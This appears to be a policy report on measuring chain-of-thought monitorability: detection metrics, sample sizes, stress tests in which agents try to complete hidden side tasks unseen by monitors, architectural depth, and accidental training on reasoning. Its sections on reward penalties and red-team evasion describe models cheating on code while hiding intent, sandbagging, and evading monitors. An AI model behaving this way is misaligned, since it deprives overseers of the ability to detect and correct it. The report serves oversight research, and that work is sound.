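The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that the monitor identifies, and the true negative rate is the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score of 0.25 is no better than chance. A monitor that correctly classifies 90% of positive cases and 95% of negative cases scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

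Multiplying the share of harmful acts a monitor catches by the share of harmless acts it clears gives a score that doesn't show which kind of mistake the monitor makes more often. One monitor might catch 95% of harmful acts and clear 60% of harmless ones, while another catches 60% and clears 95%. Both score 0.57, but the second misses eight times as many harmful acts. A government should ask for the two rates separately.

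The formula is also harder to apply to intervention tests, because evaluators don't know which answers the hint caused. In the example where the note caused at least 60% of the C answers, a common workaround gives the monitor a full score if it flags any 60% or more of those answers. A weak hint makes this too easy, since a monitor could get a full score by flagging a handful of runs. Evaluators therefore discard hints that barely affect the model. Each model is then tested on a different set of questions, which makes models harder to compare.

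Guan and colleagues found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". One exception was Scruples, a sycophancy test on which monitorability was very low. Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. The researchers found the trade-off between model size and CoT length behind the monitorability tax by comparing models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute.

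The researchers also found that evaluators can generally improve detection by asking a model a follow-up question after it answers, such as whether it used the hint, and letting the monitor read the new CoT as well. This helped most with models that had reasoned only briefly. Showing the monitor the follow-up answer without its CoT helped less, so the models' reasoning revealed more than their answers to the user. OpenAI considers these results preliminary.

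The suite's first results came from models such as o3 and GPT-5, before OpenAI reported Astra's decline and linked reinforcement learning to greater controllability. Guan and colleagues had warned that much larger training runs might change their conclusion, and that conclusion is no longer good evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless.

METR's prototype from January 2026 more closely resembles the work an AI agent does inside a company. METR gave each agent an ordinary main task, such as looking up election figures, and a secret side task, such as installing a software package with a known security flaw. A monitor read a transcript of the run without knowing the side task and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something besides the main task. METR set the alarm threshold so that each monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, then counted the side tasks that agents completed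 without being caught.

More capable agents avoided detection more often, while more capable monitors caught more of them. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the gap in ability between the two seemed to predict whether the agent was caught. The best monitors mostly missed runs in which the agent could work out the side task in its reasoning and then write a short answer. Sometimes a monitor detected a strange action but classified it as harmless.

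METR acknowledges that the prototype had only six main tasks and nine side tasks and that most agents were clumsy, so the results are weak evidence about agents that are good at hiding. The alarm threshold was also unreliable. Even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determined where a 5% threshold fell, and once METR allowed for this, the widest confidence intervals spanned about 50 percentage points. METR counted transcripts that were too long for a monitor to read as if the monitor had seen nothing suspicious, which affected 23% of runs for the weakest monitor.

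A low detection rate may also result from a weak monitor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked three OpenAI models to judge another model's analyses of computer code. The judges were given the code, the CoT, the final answer and the correct answer, but they put only 42% of one model's analyses in the right category. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 53%. In one case, all three judges accepted a coherent explanation of a security flaw that didn't exist. Two human experts working from the same material agreed with each other moderately well.

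An evaluator should therefore have people read a sample of the cases the monitor missed. If the evidence is plain in the CoT, the evaluator needs a better monitor. If people can't find it either, the problem is more likely to be the model's reasoning.

### Monitoring uplift

The evaluator measures uplift by running the same monitor on the same transcripts twice, once with the CoT and once without. Both runs need the same false-alarm rate, or the monitor could appear to improve just by raising more alarms. The developer has to supply the raw CoTs but doesn't have to rerun the model.

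In METR's experiment, monitors caught 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks when they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% when they could. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 72% and 78%. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which might explain the smaller gain, but monitors also had less room to improve because they already caught Claude so often. The two models' figures come from different sets of runs, so they aren't directly comparable.

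METR corrected the GPT-5 figures twice. The original post gave 39% and 92%, an implied uplift of 53 points. The first correction changed them to 30% and 88%, which raised the uplift to 58 points. METR published the current figures in July 2026, and they imply an uplift of 28 points. METR deserves credit for publishing the corrections, but for six months a policymaker could have believed that the CoT was about twice as useful as it was. Before a government acts on a result, a second team should recalculate it from the scores of individual runs.

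High detection doesn't imply high uplift. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a monitor judged correctly in all 22 cases whether a false claim of expert support had changed a model's answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer also got all 22 right, so the CoT wasn't necessary, though it may have been informative. Uplift can even be negative, as it was in the UK AISI simulation.

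Here is an invented example of the calculation. A monitor catches 170 of 200 harmful runs (85%) when it can read the CoT. On another 200 harmful runs, without the CoT, it catches 120 (60%). The uplift is 25 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.043

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either side of the estimate, so the true uplift is probably between 17 and 33 points. That whole range is above zero, so the CoT clearly helps this monitor.

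Using the same 200 runs for both conditions would usually narrow the interval. Suppose the monitor catches 56 runs only with the CoT and 6 only without it. The uplift is still 25 points, but the interval shrinks to about 7 points either way.

### How many runs it takes to compare two versions

Governments will often want to know whether a new version of a model is harder to monitor than the last. Testing this takes many more runs than showing that the CoT is useful at all, because the difference between versions is usually smaller.

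Suppose, again as an invented example, that a monitor's true detection rate falls from 85% for one version to 80% for the next. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power), using the usual 5% significance level. The number of harmful runs needed for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 900

With 200 runs per version, the evaluator would detect the same fall only about a quarter of the time. A result of "no significant decline" from a test of that size would be very weak evidence that there was no fall, and a developer that wanted that result could get it by running a small test.

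The sample clause for a domestic rule, which uses 400 cases per model and a five-point margin, has a related weakness. If the true rate fell from 90% to 85%, the measured fall would exceed the margin only about half the time, compared with nearly nine times in ten if the true rate fell to 82%. A government that wants to detect five-point falls should therefore set a tighter margin or require more cases.

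These calculations assume that every run is independent. But evaluators often run the same task several times, and a monitor that misses one run of a task tends to miss the others. If 900 runs consist of 90 tasks repeated ten times, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.3, they contain about as much information as 243 independent runs. METR acknowledges that its intervals didn't directly account for its choice of side tasks. Evaluators should add more tasks before adding more repeats, and should report the number of distinct tasks as well as the number of runs.

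### Testing a model that is trying to hide its reasoning

A model could do well on all these tests because it has no incentive to hide its reasoning. In an ordinary test, two models might both write openly about cheating, even though one could easily have hidden it. An evaluator can tell them apart only by pushing both to conceal their reasoning and measuring how well they do it.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to run such stress tests and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check that the company had described its evidence accurately, run their own experiments and publish what they found. Redwood Research suggests doing this about every six months for every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier.

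One of Redwood Research's proposed tests, like METR's, gives the model an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one. A red team, which plays the attacker, pushes the model to complete the harmful task covertly while the monitor tries to catch it. Redwood Research wants the team to apply several levels of pressure, because a model that fails to hide its reasoning after a mild attempt might succeed after a more determined one. The model might also be underperforming deliberately. A good result is therefore only as convincing as the red team's effort, so the evaluator should report how much time and skill went into the attack.

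Evaluators can also study real incidents of misbehaviour from the developer's records. They would check whether the CoT stated the decision to misbehave and the plan for doing it, and look for the largest reasoning step the model left out. These cases are more realistic than invented ones, but the developer has to find them first, and it is more likely to have found those where the CoT revealed the misbehaviour.

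Redwood Research's most demanding idea is an auditing game, in which investigators examine a model with a planted fault and try to explain what it does wrong, when and why. This tests whether overseers can understand a model's misbehaviour, not just notice it, but building realistic faulty models takes a lot of work.

Evaluators should word stress-test results carefully, because Astra's ability to evade a monitor when instructed to doesn't establish that it does so unprompted. Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Evaluators should publish how often attacks succeed but keep the details of successful attacks private, since a full description could help someone defeat the monitors that companies are using.

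### Whether faithfulness is the right target

Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters for oversight. Fazl Barez and colleagues at Oxford argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a model's written reasoning can be coherent without reflecting the computation behind its answer. According to Li and colleagues, Barez's team found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treated written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable, with higher rates in fields such as medicine.

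In a separate 2025 paper, Emmons and colleagues distinguished a CoT that rationalises an answer from one that does the computation. They argued that a monitor watching a model at work needs the CoT to be monitorable, meaning that it contains enough evidence to spot a harmful act. If a model writes that it is about to send a customer's money to a stranger, the monitor can stop the transfer even if the model gives a false reason. Emmons and colleagues also object to faithfulness as a practical standard, because nobody can measure it directly without being able to read the model's internal computation as reasoning.

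Li and colleagues argue that neither property can substitute for the other. A faithful CoT may be too technical for the monitor to follow, as some of the code analyses might have been. A monitor may also succeed when the CoT isn't faithful, as could have happened in the experiment with 22 cases. *Lie to Me* cites similar findings that models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors. Li and colleagues want anyone making a claim about oversight to list the links between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict, and to mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed.

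For a government checking a promise about monitoring, it is better to test whether monitors detect harmful behaviour than whether the CoT is faithful. Detection is closer to what the government cares about, and an evaluator can measure it against known cases. Faithfulness tests are still worth running because they can reveal why detection has fallen. They matter more when someone plans to use the CoT as an explanation, for example when a hospital records the grounds for a diagnosis or an investigator decides whether a model meant to cause harm. Barez and colleagues' warning applies fully to such uses.

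### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may reason more openly than it would in deployment. OpenAI lists limited realism and models' growing awareness of being evaluated among the weaknesses of its monitorability test suite. In a September 2026 revision of the Astra system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

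Evaluators can look in the CoT for signs that the model recognizes it is being tested. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader will score or reward the model. An evaluator could count the runs that contain such remarks and compare the monitor's detection rate in runs with and without them. If detection is much higher in the runs where the model mentions a test, the overall score is probably too optimistic. But this only works if the model writes such thoughts down. A less monitorable model will tend to mention tests less often, so a fall in the count could mean that the model has become harder to monitor.

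Evaluators can improve the tests by making them more realistic. They can build cases from records of actual work, give the model the same tools and instructions it has in deployment, and mix the cases with real tasks. They can also apply the monitor to a random sample of real use, although they won't know how many harmful acts the sample contains.

Models that rarely misbehave are harder to test, because a thousand runs might contain only three harmful acts, too few to estimate a detection rate. Evaluators can instruct the model to misbehave, but it may reason differently when it chooses to do so itself. They can also use neutral tests, such as identifying which theorem the model used, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well these predict real failures.

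### The lack of a shared benchmark

Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard set of monitorability tests. Several groups have adopted g-mean², but they apply it differently. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* keeps an intervention only if it changes the model's output in at least 5% of instances. *Learning to Be Monitored* calculates the true negative rate only from runs that contain the intervention. A score of 0.7 in one paper may therefore indicate better or worse monitorability than 0.7 in another.

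Researchers disagree about what the score measures. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the model, independent of the monitor's abilities. OpenAI treats it as depending on both the model and the monitor, and found that monitors that were larger or reasoned for longer generally did better. OpenAI's view fits the evidence better. This is a problem for governments because if a developer upgrades its monitor at the same time as its model, the score can hold steady while the model's reasoning becomes less informative.

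A shared benchmark would therefore have to specify the monitor and the false-alarm rate as well as the tasks. All evaluators could also include the same open-weight model in every evaluation. If two evaluators got very different scores for that model, they would know, before drawing any conclusions about the developers, that their methods differed.

The scored cases should stay private, but a fully secret benchmark would be hard for anyone else to check. A government could publish the procedure and some practice cases, and replace some of the scored cases each year. It should also require the three categories of controllability, the monitor's two error rates and the stress-test results to be reported separately, because a single monitorability score could stay the same while one of them got much worse.

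## Checking the architecture for hidden reasoning

Behavioural tests examine what a model writes. An evaluator can also work out how much reasoning a model's design lets it do without writing it down, sometimes before the developer has trained the model.

### How a design can reduce the need to write

An ordinary transformer with 60 layers can run at most 60 layer-steps in a row before it has to write a token. Theorists had already proved that a transformer of fixed depth, without a CoT, can solve only problems that suit shallow circuits, where many simple operations run side by side. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on those proofs and shows that a CoT lets the same transformer do work that has to happen in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits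 probably cannot do some kinds of planning.

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it generates each token. For example, if a hypothetical 60-layer model ran its middle 40 layers eight times and the other 20 once, it would do 20 + (40 × 8) = 340 layer-steps per token instead of 60. The repeated passes use the same weights, so they make the model deeper without adding parameters.

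Other designs carry reasoning from one step to the next as numbers. COCONUT, a 2024 design from Meta, feeds the model's final internal state back in as its next input, instead of writing a token as an ordinary model would. The table compares versions of the invented model.

| Design | How reasoning continues without text | Longest unwritten chain, in layer-steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | It doesn't, beyond one token | 60 |
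| Looped: middle 40 layers run eight times | Repeated passes before each token | 340 |
| Looped, with one cache shared by all passes | Late passes over one token feed early passes over the next | Grows with every token |
| Latent reasoning: 1,000 internal "thoughts" | The final state becomes the next input | 60,000 |
| Memory that stores internal states | Later sessions pick up the stored states | No fixed limit |

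The shared cache is easy to overlook. A transformer caches its results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. If every pass of a looped model reads from and writes to the same cache, the first pass over a new token can use results from the last pass over the previous token, and the unwritten chain continues through the whole text. An evaluator who knows only that a model is looped therefore can't tell whether its depth has grown slightly or enormously.

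A model's reasoning can be unreadable even when the model writes it out in tokens. In "abstract CoT", developers train a model to reason in newly invented tokens that have no human meaning, though the output looks like an ordinary stream of tokens.

### Opaque serial depth

Layer counts are a poor basis for a rule because nobody has an agreed definition of a layer. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth as a replacement. They treat everything the model computes in response to a prompt as one large circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They then mark the points that people can read, normally the prompt, the CoT and the answer. The depth is the length of the longest path between readable points:

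opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of [ min over circuits C that compute u from other readable points (longest path in C) ]

Taking the minimum prevents an inefficient implementation from making a model look deeper than it is. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise an impractically large table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

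Nobody can search every possible circuit, so in practice the calculation gives an upper bound. The evaluator takes the circuit that the model's code implies and adds up the steps along its longest path. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, because the circuit can add many pairs at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

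- The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies an activation function: 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds, and applies the function: 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers: 3 steps.

The total is 9. They did the same for Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, first by hand and then with a program that reads the model's code.

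| Model | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program's figures are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses shortcuts, such as folding one addition into a larger sum. But it runs in seconds, while a hand calculation can take hours. It also needs only the architecture, not a trained model. For a trial mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the program gave a figure of 4,096. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that such models are probably shallower than dense ones, though a single trial model is weak evidence.

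An upper bound is useful to a regulator because, if calculated honestly, it can't understate the true depth. A low figure therefore shows that the depth is low, but a high figure might only mean that nobody looked hard for shortcuts.

The count of 340 layer-steps for the invented model leaves out all the operations inside each layer. It also leaves out the length of the text, and the possibility that a shallower circuit could do the same job. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer with L layers, internal width d and a text of S tokens:

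depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

For a model with a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. The unlooped model has a depth of 5,160 and the looped one 29,240. The ratio is still about 5.7, but only because every layer in the example is alike. Sheffield and colleagues, working at Redwood Research, found no open-source CoT model with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth.

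Their figures aren't comparable with the Gemma figures above, because they count any operation on two 32-bit numbers as one step, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow a narrower set of operations. A limit of "no deeper than 20,000" would therefore be almost meaningless unless the rule specified a method for counting steps.

### Deciding which steps count as readable

The result depends heavily on which points the evaluator marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use the text at a given point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or examining how training shaped that text. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people is more likely to mean what it appears to mean.

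Sheffield and colleagues turn the second approach into a stricter rule. They count a step as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training (apart from a few markers), and hasn't since been altered to treat those tokens as a different kind of data. Without the last condition, a developer could translate a model's internal state into a long passage of text, translate it back, and claim that the model reasons in language, even if the passage restores the state almost perfectly and is therefore only an encoding of it.

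A regulator can apply this rule before training starts, using the architecture, the training plan and the intended settings. But the measure doesn't reflect what ordinary training does to the CoT. If reinforcement learning turns the reasoning into gibberish, the gibberish still counts as readable and the depth doesn't change. The question-answering approach would detect this, but it requires a finished model and its scores are open to dispute. It makes sense to use the stricter rule to decide what to train and monitorability tests to decide what to deploy.

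### Redwood Research's reporting proposal

In its September 2026 proposal, Redwood Research also asks companies to report the depth of the near-frontier models it wants stress-tested, including internal prototypes. Covering prototypes lets outside scientists study a new design while the company can still abandon it fairly easily.

Each company would publish its method and roughly how depth varies across these models, ideally including the deepest one in more than trivial use and the ones its staff use most. It would state each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, for example "2.4 times Gemma 3 27B". A multiple reveals less about the design than a layer count does. It also cancels out much of the disagreement over how to measure depth, as long as the company looks equally hard for shortcuts in both models.

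Redwood Research thinks an outside evaluator could verify the report without seeing the architecture. Interviews with employees, plus a way for staff to contact the evaluator if the report is false, could be enough. An interviewer could ask several engineers separately how many times each layer runs, whether that number changes with the reasoning setting, and whether internal states pass between tokens, sessions or agents. Answering would take a few hours of staff time and reveal limited information about the architecture.

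Interviews are weaker when only a handful of people know the design, because those people also have the most reason to protect it. Without asking to see the design, a government could ask the developer to run Google DeepMind's open-source calculator on its own machines while the evaluator watched, and to hand over only the resulting number. The evaluator would still need proof that the code belonged to the model in use. The calculator also covers only part of one programming framework, JAX, so some companies would have to extend or adapt it. Even so, this check might be an acceptable exception in arrangements that exclude architecture by default, such as Anthropic's with METR.

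Besides the six-monthly outside review of monitorability, Redwood Research suggests that companies might need an extra one whenever a new method makes a near-frontier model significantly deeper. It also wants each company to publish an architecture policy that explains:

- which designs the company thinks could allow much more latent reasoning, and how it would identify them;
- what test results would persuade it that such a design had not reduced monitorability;
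- how it trades performance against monitorability in its research.

Companies would also disclose roughly what share of their research computing and staff they devote to such designs. Rivals might find this the most useful disclosure, because it would show whether a company was moving toward these designs before it had a model to test. The policy would be only as strict as the company chose to make it. A government could make it stricter by requiring, as Shah and Dragan suggest, that a developer show a new design can be monitored as well as the current one before switching.

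Depth is only a partial measure of hidden communication between agents. If two agents exchange internal states rather than text, an overseer can't read their conversation, even though depth may rise only slightly. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to say separately whether agents communicate this way, share memories stored as internal states, or receive parts of one another's caches.

### No-CoT capability as a second proxy

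Depth measures how much room a model has for unwritten reasoning. To measure how much the model can do without writing its reasoning down (its no-CoT capability), an evaluator gives it problems, lets it write only the answer, and records how hard the problems can get before it fails. UK AISI did this for Astra with maths problems.

A model's depth and its no-CoT capability (what it can do without writing out its reasoning) can change independently. For example, some developers have trained models to do in a single pass through the layers what previously took several written steps. This can raise no-CoT capability without making the model deeper.

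A more capable model tends to be better at everything, so a rise in no-CoT capability isn't alarming in itself. Redwood Research suggests comparing it with the rise in overall capability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Suppose earlier models gained two points overall for every point they gained without a CoT, and a new architecture adds six points to both scores. On the old trend, six points without a CoT would have come with twelve overall, so the new design has improved unwritten reasoning disproportionately.

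The test has to be set up carefully to be fair. A model that always reasons in writing may do badly when it first has to answer immediately, so Redwood Research wants developers to fine-tune it on similar tasks beforehand. Evaluators also need to decide how to treat filler, such as a row of dots before the answer. One contributor to *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, an online discussion, argues that filler can't let a model do more sequential steps than its layers allow. But it lets the model do more work in parallel, which could still help it solve more serial problems. A latent-reasoning model can run a thousand internal steps while writing nothing, so evaluators should allow it as many steps as it gets in deployment.

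Maths problems are also only a proxy for the hidden reasoning that worries overseers. Redwood Research would prefer to measure how well a model can plan to subvert its overseers without writing out its reasoning, but such tests are harder to build.

### What OpenAI found about training and design

In OpenAI's November 2026 study, Pachocki and 14 co-authors found that models could do more without a chain of thought (CoT) when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it was better at predicting the next token in text it hadn't seen. Some architectural changes also improved no-CoT capability.

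The study's finding that reinforcement learning can raise controllability conflicts with earlier work. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the March 2026 study that introduced CoT-Control found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers cut controllability more than tenfold. The effect may depend on the model and the kind of training, so an evaluator should measure controllability before and after a training run rather than assume it will rise or fall.

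The finding on perplexity has wider consequences because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. If better prediction makes models better at unwritten reasoning, developers will lose some monitorability by scaling up, even if they leave the architecture unchanged. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits this pattern. It was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

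A ban on looped or latent designs would therefore slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it. A government would also want to track pretraining. OpenAI has made that somewhat easier by publishing perplexity figures for its base models, and Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that scores depend on the dataset and on how text is split into tokens. This makes the figures better for tracking one developer than for comparing several.

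### The dispute over Astra's design

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of Astra. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, writes that the method is appealing because it can reduce the computing needed for each prompt. According to TNW, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

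Pachocki objected to what he called "confused reporting". According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Their statement nearly confirms that Astra is looped, but OpenAI didn't describe the design, and Pachocki promised more detail later. Other reports claimed that OpenAI had deliberately limited visibility into Astra's outputs to improve its capabilities, but the company had not confirmed this when TNW wrote.

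The most specific public evidence is Pachocki's statement that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he is right, Astra isn't a large latent-reasoning model, which would be far deeper. But outsiders can't calculate Astra's depth from this, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's architecture and Pachocki didn't specify how he measured depth. The comparison with GPT-4 may also understate the recent increase. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. Open models have barely become deeper since GPT-4, and even a doubling would equal years of ordinary scaling.

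OpenAI's statements also leave open whether Astra's architecture contributed to its decline in CoT monitorability. In the system card, the company was quite confident that architecture didn't explain Astra's higher controllability. This is compatible with its November study, which found that some architectural changes raise a different property, no-CoT capability. OpenAI attributed most of the decline in monitorability to shorter CoTs, and a deeper model might write shorter CoTs because it needs them less. Pretraining is another possible explanation. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's perplexity figures as showing little progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then a large improvement by GPT-6.2. Astra arrived during that improvement, so outsiders can't separate the effect of its architecture from that of better prediction.

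An evaluator could narrow down the question by learning the depths of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, measured by the same method, the number of passes at each reasoning setting, and whether later tokens can read the results of earlier tokens' final passes. If OpenAI trained comparable models with and without looping, their scores without chain of thought would help most. OpenAI could give an evaluator all of this information without publishing the design.

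### Whether looping hides reasoning

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours and questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought. His doubt is reasonable, because a looped model still writes tokens, and a developer that replaced 120 separate layers with two passes through 60 would leave the depth about the same. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because once one company loops its layers a little, rivals may loop theirs more.

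*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the most direct test so far, which ran two small looped models, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, at four, six and eight passes. In stress tests, the models had either instructions to conceal something or information about a monitor. Under these conditions, a monitor that read only the CoT did worse with more passes on one group of tasks, which covered logic, science and engineering. Its performance stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks.

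Monitoring actions alone gave more erratic results. When the models weren't told to hide anything, the smaller model's score on a legal task fell from 93% at four passes to 32% at eight, while the larger model's rose slightly, from 96% to 99%. If looping simply hid reasoning, the scores should have fallen more consistently. But these models are much smaller than frontier models, and a model that can barely solve a problem has little spare ability to hide how it did so. The experiment therefore doesn't settle what looping would do in a model like Astra.

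### Where the proxies mislead

Depth limits how much a model can reason without writing, but the model may use very little of that capacity. The invented model's 340 layer-steps could mostly refine a guess about the next word. An evaluator who found a depth of 29,240 would have good reason to run stress tests, but no evidence that the model had concealed anything. The evaluator would learn more from a no-CoT test, which shows that the model can solve certain problems without written reasoning, but not that it hides its reasoning when it is free to write.

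Some designs also score too high. Sheffield and colleagues think DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high score reflects a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. They take the extra depth of Kimi-K3, another open model, more seriously because its architecture passes more information along internally.

A low score can be falsely reassuring for two reasons besides garbled text. First, some text-diffusion models, which draft and revise a whole passage at once, have low depth because each draft consists of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues still expect these drafts to be harder to follow than a normal CoT. Second, a shallow model trained on a latent-reasoning model's outputs might pick up skills it couldn't have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its wording. Companies should therefore report the depth of any model they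 use as a teacher, even if nobody else uses it.

These errors affect where a government could sensibly set a limit on depth. There is no natural gap between an ordinary model and a lightly looped one, so a tight limit would catch harmless designs and provoke disputes over method. But a latent-reasoning model that runs for a thousand steps is far deeper than today's open models. A ceiling several times above the deepest current open model would therefore remain workable despite most disagreements about how to count depth. A marked increase in depth below that ceiling could trigger monitorability tests without implying that the developer had broken a rule.

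## Checking training records, stored reasoning and staff testimony

Promises about training are the hardest promises about readable reasoning to check from outside. An evaluator can score a finished model's chains of thought or calculate the depth of its architecture, but the model's weights don't list what the developer rewarded.

Even developers can get this wrong about their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, had read CoTs they weren't supposed to. Anthropic's error affected three models. If a company with all the records can miss such an error, an outsider without them has very little chance of noticing it.

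### How a penalty teaches a model to hide its reasoning

Researchers had worried before 2025 that training on a CoT would make it less useful for monitoring. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published prominent experimental evidence of this in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat, and had a weaker model, GPT-4o, read its CoT. This monitor caught cheating far better than one that saw only the model's actions. The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that revealing cheating in the CoT lowered the model's reward. A little of this pressure helped. With too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate but hid its intention from the monitor.

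Suppose, for example, that a model can solve a coding task honestly only 20% of the time. It earns one point for passing the tests and loses one if its chain of thought mentions cheating.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 1 | 1 |

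The developer wants to discourage cheating, but the penalty applies only to writing about it. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so over many attempts the model shifts towards cheating without writing about it.

OpenAI has designed its current monitoring around this problem. NDTV Profit reports that when a training sample sets off a monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. An auditor can check this much more easily than OpenAI's broader aim of avoiding strong pressure on the CoT. The auditor would take flagged samples from the monitor's log, find them in the training records, and confirm that each kept its original reward and stayed in the run.

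### Accidental breaches that developers have disclosed

The largest accidental breach so far involved Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the model's CoT to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the CoTs of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

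OpenAI found its own breach by building a system that detects training on CoTs and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete records of its attempts at tasks) were affected. OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little damage, because its graders gave similar scores with and without the CoT and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on its monitorability score.

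The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed but described damage that these tests could miss. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the exposure had suppressed something like this at roughly 3%.

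In that scenario, the grader would have marked down 0.1% of 1.5% of trajectories, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error, so the pressure would be weaker than the review suggests. Whether 15 in a million is enough to change a model depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company keeps secret for commercial reasons. An auditor with access to the training records could look up that amount.

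The reviewer also found that the evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumed that OpenAI had reported it selectively. A regulator will sometimes have to make that assumption about a company's evidence. Still, outsiders know about these breaches because the companies disclosed them, and OpenAI added information to its post after Redwood Research asked for it.

### Auditing the claim that graders don't see the CoT

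Suppose a developer claims that "automated graders do not see the chain of thought". An auditor working on the developer's premises could test the claim like this:

1. List every grader in the reward code, for every training environment, and note which parts of the model's output the code sends to it.
2. Collect the exact text that the graders received. The code shows what the engineers intended, but a formatting error can let the CoT through anyway.
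3. Read the configuration of each training run to find out which graders and which version of the code it used. Today's code may be clean when last spring's wasn't.
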